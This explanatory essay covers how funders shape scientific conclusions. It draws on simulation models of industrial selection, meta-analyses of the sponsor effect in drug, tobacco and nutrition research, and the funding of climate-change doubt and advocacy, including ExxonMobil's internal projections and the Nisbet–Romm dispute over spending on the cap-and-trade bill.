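### The heart-rhythm drugs

Industrial selection, unlike the propagandist in this model, changes what scientists do, because it gives some of them more money than others. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed these drugs, believing that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent fatal heart attacks.

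Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make irregular beats worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular beats instead, which cost far less and could give a result in days or weeks.

Drug companies funded the researchers who counted beats. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. The companies funded other people's work rather than attacking these researchers. When R. A. Winkle, an early enthusiast for the drugs, noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began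 to test them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Counting beats became the normal method, even among scientists with no industry money.

The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) finally tested whether the drugs saved lives. It compared them with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so by the usual measure the treatment worked in all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The companies' own data on these two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article on the interim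 results. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anybody. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The case is good evidence that the companies selected whom to pay, but weaker evidence that the money had no effect on its recipients, because researchers who had seen Winkle lose his contracts had a reason not to change their minds. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding cannot influence what researchers believe or which experiments they choose.

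### How a field shifts

In their simulation, twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a success rate of 0.45 against 0.5. Each researcher measures success in a particular way, and some methods make the drug look better than it is. The company funds researchers whose methods overstate the drug's performance by more than a set margin, which lets them run more trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to adopt his method. If a researcher who runs 75 trials a round gets money for another 100, the next newcomer becomes more than twice as likely to choose his method.

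Even small amounts of company money made the researchers much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made them less likely still, although every researcher reported honestly and updated correctly on the evidence. The funding had no such effect when all of them used the same method, since the company then had no reason to prefer one researcher over another. But a wide variety of methods also made the field less accurate without any company money, so industrial selection worsened an existing problem.

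Public funding can make matters worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported the most productive researchers, the agency gave much of its money to researchers the company had already made productive. The field did considerably better when the agency ignored trials the company had paid for. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers often fail to disclose industry funding properly.

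They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation knows from the start which methods will suit it. In their version, which has 100 scientists, the company has to learn this by funding some of them and seeing what they find. It still turned the field against the truth when the scientists' methods varied enough. That result is less surprising than it sounds, because these scientists learn only from funded research, so a sole funder controls all the evidence they see. Their test with two funders is more informative. When a second funder chose scientists at random, the company could mislead the field only if methods varied more. They suggest that public agencies consider awarding some grants by lottery, usually among proposals that have passed a quality check.

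### Accurate research on other causes

A company can also fund sound research on something other than its product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which paid for and publicised research on exercise and obesity. Coca-Cola's critics complained that this research drew attention away from sugary drinks, not that it was false.

O'Connor and Freeborn use probabilities to show why such research can change a rational person's mind. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that sugary drinks cause obesity and 0.4 that inactivity does. She thinks obesity would rise with probability 0.1 if neither were a cause, 0.8 if one were, and 0.9 if both were. When she learns that obesity has risen, she should raise her credence that sugary drinks are a cause to 0.77. If good research then convinces her that inactivity is a cause, she should lower it to 0.63,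 because inactivity already explains much of the rise.

Her credence of 0.63 is right for the evidence she has. The harm comes from the research on sugary drinks that she has not seen. O'Connor and Freeborn similarly say that companies give people too much information about other causes and too little about their own products. They add that scientists' values and journalists' interests can produce the same imbalance without any company planning it.

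Bak-Coleman and colleagues also see distraction in research on social media. One Facebook study, for instance, concluded that users were more responsible for political polarisation than the company's algorithm. That may be true, but the company can change its algorithm more easily than anyone can change users' behaviour, so a regulator still needs to know how much the algorithm contributes.

### Readers who allow for selection

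The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model never suspect that anyone is choosing what they hear, but real policy makers often do, and may discount what an interested party tells them. Weatherall and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying how people could adjust for filtered evidence, though they warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation. Readers can also be too suspicious. If the five studies in the earlier example were the only ones run, a reader who assumed that fifteen favourable studies had been withheld would reach a credence of 0.98 when the evidence supported 0.12.

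The model also assumes that policy makers receive raw results, whereas most real ones hear conclusions. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, tested how much such choices matter by having the same simulated scientists communicate in different ways. Sharing results directly generally made groups more accurate. When scientists only told one another which side they believed, groups generally did worse than if nobody had communicated at all. The numbers from any one model are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real dispute. But the general danger also appears in a different kind of model, in which scientists exchange arguments. In Schöppl's (2025) *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, industry either directed these scientists to uninformative experiments or released only misleading results from its private research. Schöppl concluded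 that both were a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions.

All of the calculations with actions A and B also depend on repetition. Scientists can test B repeatedly at a stable success rate, so some results will mislead by chance and a propagandist can share those, though a large enough study can expose them. A one-off event can't be studied this way, so nobody can run twenty studies of whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe and publicise only the five that mislead by chance. A funder can still choose among forecasters, arguments and questions, as donors may do in work on AI risk, and this resembles industrial selection more than selective sharing. A reader who suspects such a choice cannot repeat the calculation that led from 0.12 to 0.98, because she has no success rate from which to infer what the missing arguments were.

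## How far sponsors' money shifts published conclusions

The computer models describe how a funder could affect a body of research. To measure this in practice, researchers collect the published work on one question, group it by funder and compare the conclusions. The association they find between funding and conclusions is called the sponsor effect.

One of the largest sponsor effects comes from research on passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing its authors or the study's hypothesis. An author counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Affiliated authors wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking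 was harmless.

Of the 106 reviews, 31 had authors affiliated with the industry. Of those 31, 29 (94 per cent) found no harm, against 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent), so a review was seven times as likely to find no harm if its author had an industry tie. Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88.4, which is much larger because odds compare the number of reviews that found no harm with the number that did not. These odds were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. Adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year lowered the ratio only to the reported 88.4, and none of these factors predicted the conclusion. The estimate is very imprecise because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 16.4 to 476.5.

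The industry looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence, so the figures do not show that money changed anyone's mind. Some of the 31 reviews might have reached the same conclusion without the industry's money. Either way, they changed the overall balance of the literature. Of all 106 reviews, 37 per cent denied harm, almost three times the share among unaffiliated authors.

### Drug and device trials

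Few industries have had as much reason as tobacco to dispute a finding, so its figures are a poor guide to sponsorship in general. Medicine is more typical and has much more data. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pooled 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

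Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other studies favoured a product on each measure, about 76% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 80% would reach favourable conclusions. Only four papers covered side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference (ratio 1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

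The Cochrane reviewers also checked whether sponsored studies used worse methods. They found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies were better at concealing who received which treatment. So a reader who checks only for careless work will miss what causes the sponsor effect in medicine.

Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Companies had helped fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89 per cent) favoured the sponsor's treatment. Conclusions were favourable in 92 per cent of the trials that companies paid for entirely and 80 per cent of those where they shared the cost with other funders, an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4). This comparison includes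 only trials with some industry money, so it does not show how industry research differs from independent research. Doctors probably cite successful treatments more than failures, which would push up the 89 per cent. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

### Food and drink

In nutrition the samples are smaller, but companies with opposite interests sometimes pay for research on the same product. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, found 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. The results favoured the drinks in three of the four reviews funded by sweetener makers and in one of the 23 without industry funding, a ratio of 17.25 (2.34 to 127.29). The conclusions favoured the drinks in all four of the funded reviews and in 15 of the 23, a much smaller ratio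 of 1.52 (1.14 to 2.06), partly because Mandrioli and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable even if it only called the evidence inconclusive.

Sugar and water companies, which compete with the makers of sweeteners, had paid for another four reviews, and all four came out against drinks containing sweeteners. If four favourable and four unfavourable conclusions had been assigned to these eight reviews at random, the chance of every conclusion matching its sponsor's interests would have been 1 in 70. Eight reviews is a very small sample, but this is the most telling comparison in the study, because a general difference between company and university research could not explain why reviews funded by competing industries reached opposite conclusions.

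*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing the sponsors, and a third classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. This mattered because one of the institutions behind the study, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, is a consumer group that campaigns on food. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding alone as with none, though the confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that none of the 16 experiments in this sample funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of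 the other 19.

A broader survey found no clear effect. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). This falls just short of statistical significance because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. But the estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs and devices, so the survey is better read as weak evidence of a moderate effect than as evidence of none. The survey had very little evidence on whether sponsorship affected studies' results, as opposed to their conclusions. Two reports found no link between sponsorship and statistical significance, while one found that industry-sponsored studies of soft drinks measured smaller harms.

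### Trials of the same drugs

Companies may choose to fund trials of the products they expect to do well. If so, sponsored trials would have better results even if nobody had biased them.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in a trial was 49 per cent larger when its manufacturer was involved.

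Oostrom found that companies back more effective drugs and also test them against weaker competitors. Neither practice can explain the 49 per cent, because she compared only trials that tested the same drug against the same rival. The trials still differed in other ways, as those of the antidepressant paroxetine show. When its maker was involved, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded, against 31 per cent on a placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent. The drug's advantage fell from 16 points to 2, but patients on the placebo had also responded more often in the sponsored trials.

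Outside psychiatry, comparisons of similar trials have found smaller differences. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,725 trials within meta-analyses, which pool trials that address the same question. It divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the rest, so a result below 1 means commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit. The ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no effect. It was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in the underlying studies that assessed whether a funder was in a position to influence the trial, not just whether it had paid.

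A larger project by some of the same researchers has assembled 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. On this estimate, if independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 per cent, commercial trials would find a cut of 28 per cent. For heart treatments, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no difference (1.01), but only 12 per cent of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a difference.

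Sponsorship may distort published conclusions about psychiatric drugs especially badly. Many of these drugs beat a placebo by only a modest margin, and the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model was most effective when differences were small.

### From the sponsor to the conclusion

These studies suggest that sponsorship usually affects reviews and conclusions more than measured effects. Authors have more freedom when writing reviews and conclusions. Once a trial has started, its main result depends largely on what happens to the patients, while a reviewer decides which studies to include, which flaws to forgive and how much doubt to express. Lesser and colleagues add that companies sponsor symposia and can leave out speakers who disagree with them, and that journals often publish the symposium papers as supplements.

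The pattern has exceptions. In the reviews of sweetened drinks, the reported results differed more than the conclusions. Laboratory findings can also differ sharply by funding source. In *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, Fugh-Berman (2013) gives the example of erythropoietin, a treatment for anaemia in cancer patients. Of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that it triggered signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by its manufacturers reported such signals.

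Even in trials, a sponsor can influence the result before the first patient enrols, for instance through its choice of comparator, the treatment against which its product is tested. An older or weaker treatment is easier to beat, and a placebo is usually easier still. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* discusses a survey of trials in three major medical journals, which found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo. They were also more likely to conceal the treatment from patients or staff and to post their results in a public registry.

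The choice of patients also affects a trial's conclusions. In 1996 an independent analysis found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, relieved mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that concluded the herb did not work for major depression. Critics objected that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help them. The two findings could both be correct, because they concern depression of different severity.

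Sponsors may also influence results through their choice of dose. A rival drug will look less effective if patients get too little of it and harder to tolerate if they get too much. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* (Van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2013) lists dosing among the ways industry can influence an outcome. In the psychiatric trials Oostrom studied, though, sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same drugs used similar doses.

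Researchers also choose what to measure. In the survey of major journals, industry-funded trials more often used a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for what patients care about. Irregular heartbeats were the surrogate outcome for the heart-rhythm drugs.

For psychiatric drugs, Oostrom's evidence suggests that the sponsor effect comes mainly from selective publication. Companies were more likely to publish a trial when their drug did well, and this tendency was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. She estimated that including the missing trials would reduce the sponsor effect by about half under one assumption about their number and by about 90 per cent under another. The features of trial design she could observe accounted for only 4 per cent of the effect, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from minus 38 to 45 per cent.

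This is close to biased production in the models, and it would explain why Cochrane found a sponsor effect without finding worse methods. Fugh-Berman cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials that is consistent with this explanation. Within two years of the trials' completion, researchers had published 32 per cent of those that industry paid for entirely, 54 per cent of government trials and 56 per cent of those with nonprofit funding. The sponsor effect in Oostrom's data shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules on openness changed in the same period, so registration may explain only part of the decline.

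Sponsorship can also affect how a paper words its conclusions. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies (0.83 times as often, 0.70 to 0.98). A well-known example is EXCEL, a trial that compared stents with bypass surgery for blocked heart arteries. Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, recount that after five years the two groups did not differ on the main outcome, which combined deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the stent patients had died. The manuscript played this down, and the chairman of the trial's surgical committee resigned before publication. The maker of the stents had sponsored the trial, but money may not have been the only influence. The cardiologists who ran the trial with the surgeons also had a professional interest in stents, because cardiologists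 insert them and surgeons do not.

### Hidden ties and doubtful labels

Measuring the sponsor effect requires knowing who paid, and authors often do not say. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no reported funding source for 35 per cent of the trials in their larger collection. Even authors who name a sponsor may not see it as a conflict. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* examined 500 studies, of which 63 declared funding from the meat industry. Only 33 of the 63 also declared a conflict of interest.

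Undisclosed ties usually make the sponsor effect look smaller than it is, because industry-linked work ends up in the comparison group. Mandrioli and colleagues searched databases, CVs and other articles for undisclosed ties and found them in 13 of the 31 reviews. Of the 23 reviews they classed as not industry-sponsored, 14 had at least one author with financial links to food companies. The gap in conclusions widened when they sorted the reviews by authors' ties instead of by sponsor. Eighteen of the 22 reviews by authors with ties favoured sweetened drinks, compared with one of the nine by authors without ties, a ratio of 7.36 (1.15 to 47.22).

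Deciding what counts as a favourable conclusion is hard. Van Lent and colleagues assessed 472 manuscripts on drug trials, and some did not state whether the trial was meant to show that a new drug was better than an old one or only equivalent to it. If the two drugs work equally well, the trial has failed at the first purpose but succeeded at the second. Mandrioli and colleagues could not agree on how to classify the results of 12 of their 31 reviews. Hiding the sponsor's name from the people classifying the results, as Lesser and colleagues did, stops them from favouring one side, but they still have to choose a definition, and another definition might give a different ratio.

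### The funders treated as neutral

Most of these studies treat research funded by governments, universities and charities as the neutral baseline for judging industry-funded research. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 cannot show whether sponsored trials were too favourable, the others were too harsh, or both were true to some extent.

Comparisons between rival companies avoid this problem because they need no neutral party. In Oostrom's data, the sponsor effect was 39 per cent when she compared industry-funded trials with trials that no drug company had funded, and 83 per cent when she compared companies with one another. The second figure should be larger, since rival companies push in opposite directions. Together with the eight industry-funded reviews of sweetened drinks, it is good evidence that commercial sponsorship is associated with biased findings, whether or not other funders are neutral.

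Oostrom argues that academic and government researchers may also want striking results, but that this gives them no reason to prefer one drug over another. That is a fair defence of the baseline in her trials, which usually compare how well pills work. It is less convincing for a question such as whether people should drink less soda, because a health charity or government department may already have taken a side.

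Funders labelled "non-industry" can also have commercial interests. Van Lent and colleagues found nonprofit organisations owned by drug companies. Mandrioli and colleagues classed the American Diabetes Association as a nonprofit funder, although companies that make or sell sweeteners support it. Reclassifying it did not change the association they had found. Governments have commercial aims too. Lesser and colleagues put the US Department of Agriculture in a separate "industry-associated" category because it works with industry to promote particular foods.

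There is little direct evidence on how government and nonprofit funding affects conclusions. In *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, cancer trials with nonprofit funding showed little benefit on average (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.87 to 1.43), while commercially funded ones showed considerably more (1.89, 1.65 to 2.17). *What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* examined trials that had drawn letters to journals. Governments had funded 78 per cent of those in which the treatment made no difference and 44 per cent of those in which it helped. Public funders may be more willing to report failure, or they may fund doubtful treatments that companies avoid. Both studies compared trials of different treatments, so they cannot separate these explanations, and neither tested whether a funder with a cause gets the conclusions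 it hopes for.

Beliefs can distort research. The Australian obstetrician William McBride discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects, and later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too. He falsified data to support this belief and lost his medical licence. No one knows how often this happens. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues describe the research on non-financial interests as a small number of observational studies of uneven quality, which other researchers have rarely repeated. In one sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 per cent disclosed financial interests and only 4 per cent disclosed non-financial ones.

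Lesser and colleagues think that non-financial biases matter less than money because they tend to cancel out over time. One scientist makes a career from a theory and another from debunking it, whereas a company's money always pushes in the same direction. They cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests were linked to their conclusions and their other interests were not. The argument is persuasive for a field whose members hold a range of views and can all find funding. It fails if a large funder mainly supports researchers who share its convictions, because their biases then don't cancel out. Nutrition researchers call distortion that serves a cause thought righteous "white hat bias", but the large surveys of sponsorship were not designed to detect it.

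## Climate change: money for organisations on both sides

The sponsors of drug trials and nutrition reviews paid for particular pieces of research. Tobacco companies gave research grants and also had a lobbying arm. In the American dispute over climate change, much of the money has gone to organisations with permanent staff, such as think tanks, campaign groups and trade associations. A think tank can publish books, send witnesses to Congress and respond quickly to journalists. Its donors need not commission any of this work, because they can help pay the salaries of staff who already hold suitable views.

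*Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites a survey of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that played down environmental problems. Of these, 130 had links to conservative think tanks, so anyone who counted the books as 141 separate judgements would mostly have been counting the output of one political movement. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, fossil fuel companies and other businesses that depended on them began the organised campaign against climate science, and American conservatives soon joined it.

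### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company ExxonMobil funded some of these groups and also employed climate scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared their forecasts with what happened. The 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers it examined contained 16 projections of global temperature, dated between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

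Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could account for its difference from the observed trend. Ten of the 16 projections met this test, while four forecast too little warming and two too much. A projection can fail the test even if the climate model was sound, because its makers misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Allowing for that, 12 of the 16 were accurate. Some graphs contained several projections, and if each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 meet the first test. The published range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these different ways of counting.

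Vague forecasts pass this test more easily because their error bars are wide. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no better than "no change" scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19°C.

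In public the company described the science differently. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. A 1982 Exxon projection had put the difference at 1.3°C. Company scientists had also estimated in the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel reported in 1995 that scientists had detected it, but in 2004 the company was still saying that uncertainty made it impossible to judge the human role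 objectively.

Five of the 12 Exxon documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, and academics were reaching the same results, so the company was not hiding a discovery that the rest of the world lacked. Its chief executive, Raymond, may also have sincerely disbelieved its scientists. But his audience would not have guessed that the models he dismissed included Exxon's own, or that Exxon's models agreed with everyone else's.

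Supran and colleagues received funding for the study from Harvard and from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has publicly opposed ExxonMobil. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in them. ExxonMobil has said that people who accuse it of having known about climate change have reached the wrong conclusions. The documents are public, so anyone can check both sides' claims by comparing the old graphs with the temperature record.

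### Conservative donors

Oil companies supplied only part of the money for climate doubt. In *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle added up the entire income of 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change or disputed the science, using their tax returns from 2003 to 2010. Together they took in just over $900 million a year, according to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*.

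The $900 million is an upper limit on what the groups spent on climate change, and is probably far above the true figure. The groups include the American Enterprise Institute, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, which also write about taxes, health care and many other subjects, and their tax returns do not show how much they spent on each.

Brulle could trace a smaller sum to named foundations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change* puts it at nearly $560 million from 140 foundations over the eight years, or about $70 million a year, which was 8 per cent of the groups' income. Most of it came from conservative foundations, and only about 1 per cent from ExxonMobil's. The largest single source, at about 14 per cent, was a pair of linked donor-advised funds, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund. Donors to such funds recommend who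 should get their money, and the public record shows only the fund's name. By 2010 the two funds supplied about a quarter of the traceable foundation money, while open grants from ExxonMobil and from the foundations of the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, had dwindled. The timing suggests that some donors had switched to giving anonymously, but Brulle could not identify them.

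He could not say where most of the other 92 per cent came from either, so companies may have paid for much more than the foundation grants show. Still, a good deal of climate doubt came from donors with a political conviction. Many of these groups and their backers are libertarians who object to giving governments more power, as any serious plan to cut emissions would. A foundation that pays a think tank for this reason is engaged in funded advocacy, even though the think tank produces doubt about a finding of harm. When a family's fortune comes partly from oil, its convictions and its financial interests favour the same policies, and an outsider cannot tell which of them motivates its giving. Climate funding is a problem for the view that research is safer when philanthropists pay for it than when companies do, because these philanthropists supported groups that disputed a sound scientific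 finding, and some of them did it more secretly than a company could have.

### Corporate funding and what the groups wrote

Brulle counted the organisations' money, and Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, looked for a connection between that money and what they wrote. For *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (2015), he gathered 40,785 texts about climate change that 164 such organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013. He noted which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations. A computer program then scored how closely the wording of the texts matched that of US presidents, speakers in Congress and three newspapers in the same year, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

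The groups' wording grew closer to the newspapers' over the twenty years, with scores of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, but no closer to that of Congress. Groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money resembled the newspapers more than other groups did, even after Farrell allowed for their age, wealth and type. They were also more central in the network formed by people who belonged to several organisations at once. Whether a group had received any donation mattered, but the size of the donations made no detectable difference. Mother Jones' *Here's a Look at the Memes That Climate Denialists Are Funding* quotes Farrell saying that a donation "signals entry into a powerful network of influence".

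Companies may equally have chosen to fund groups that were already influential. Farrell's method cannot show whether corporate money increased a group's influence or followed it, and similar wording is weak evidence of influence in any case. A newspaper article that ridicules a think tank's claim will share much of its vocabulary, and a newspaper and a think tank may use similar words because both are writing about the same summit. Being an advocacy group or a think tank also predicted similarity to the newspapers more strongly than corporate money did, which fits the idea that donors gain most from supporting organisations that regularly talk to the press.

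In a companion study of the same texts, Farrell found that the funded groups also wrote about different things. Around 2008, for instance, some began to argue that more carbon dioxide would be good for the planet. According to Mother Jones, the groups without corporate funding never made this argument. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, other researchers later tried to link particular donors to particular claims, but gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations. Nobody has yet shown in any detail that a donor's money led a group to make a specific argument.

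### What climate philanthropy paid for

Foundations that want action on climate change have also put their money into established organisations. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, traces their strategy to the Energy Foundation, which three large foundations set up in 1991 to pool their grants. In 2007 several foundations paid for a report called *Design to Win*, which recommended a price on carbon and a shift to renewable energy. Foundations that followed it gave away more than $368 million over the next few years. Over half of this went to 25 groups, almost all of them national organisations that specialised in policy analysis and negotiation.

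Nisbet then examined 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. About a quarter of the money went to promoting renewable energy and energy efficiency, and slightly more to communication, media and mobilising the public. Another $69 million went to opposing coal, fracking and other fossil fuel development. The twenty largest recipients got $230 million, which Nisbet calls more than half the total, though by his figures it is 41 per cent.

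Some subjects got almost no money. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, received $1.3 million. No grant promoted nuclear power, America's largest source of carbon-free electricity, and $175,000 went to opposing it. Yet several expert plans for eliminating emissions relied on both technologies. Foundations could have had good reasons not to fund them, since reactors are expensive and governments and manufacturers already pay for nuclear research. But as Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* observes, opposition to nuclear power was far less unanimous than the grants suggest. The number of professional campaigners for each technology was therefore a poor guide to environmentalists' opinion.

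It is less certain whether the foundations also pressured the groups they supported. Critics allege that the Energy Foundation warned recipients who questioned its aims that they might lose their grants. Other scholars examined the grants and found that foundations had supported local activists as well as large national groups, and a wider range of strategies than the critics described. Nisbet's later data show that after the defeat of a climate bill in 2010, foundations gave more to cities, poorer communities and public campaigning, much as their critics had urged.

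### Who outspent whom?

The 2010 bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits within that limit. Many environmentalists blamed the bill's failure on their opponents' money. Nisbet (2011) disputed this in *Climate Shift*. A university press release, *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), quoted him as saying that the effort to pass the bill "may have been the best financed political cause in history".

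The climate writer Joseph Romm replied in Grist (2011) that opponents had far outspent environmentalists. Brulle, whom Nisbet had asked to review the financial analysis, had withdrawn his name from the report and helped Romm with the reply. Nisbet and Romm worked largely from the same data. The table gives the main figures for 2009. The first four rows come from Nisbet, with the third calculated from his percentages, and the last two are figures Grist used.

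| What is counted | Supporters of climate action | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue of the main groups | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |
| Part of that spending free of limits on lobbying | about $75 million | about $173 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, including allied companies | $229 million | $272 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, environmental groups against the oil and gas industry | $22.4 million | $175 million |
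| Advertising on all issues | $47.7 million | $167 million |

The environmentalists' lead in revenue has the same weakness as Brulle's $900 million. Much of the $1.7 billion went to conservation bodies that buy land and protect wildlife, including one that runs the Bronx Zoo. Nisbet assumed that the largest of these bodies spent a tenth of their budgets on climate and energy. One critic checked this against the tax return of the wildlife charity WWF and found that a tenth of its spending would have used up its entire public education budget.

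The lobbying figures depend on who counts as an ally. Nisbet reached $229 million by including the full lobbying budgets, on every subject, of companies that had endorsed cap and trade, such as General Electric and BP. Without those companies, the environmental side's total is a small fraction of that. Romm preferred a comparison in which the oil and gas industry outspent the environmental side by nearly eight to one, but it also counts lobbying on every subject and includes oil companies that had backed the bill. Neither had a figure for what anyone spent on the bill itself.

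On balance, Romm's argument was stronger. The environmental groups were larger, but their opponents had more of the kinds of money that matter most when Congress is about to vote. Pielke (2011), who defended Nisbet's report in a review, was still right to describe the contest as "two Goliaths slugging it out". Money may have affected the outcome less than either side assumed. Nisbet's report cites a study of nearly 100 American policy disputes in which the coalition with less money was no more likely to lose.

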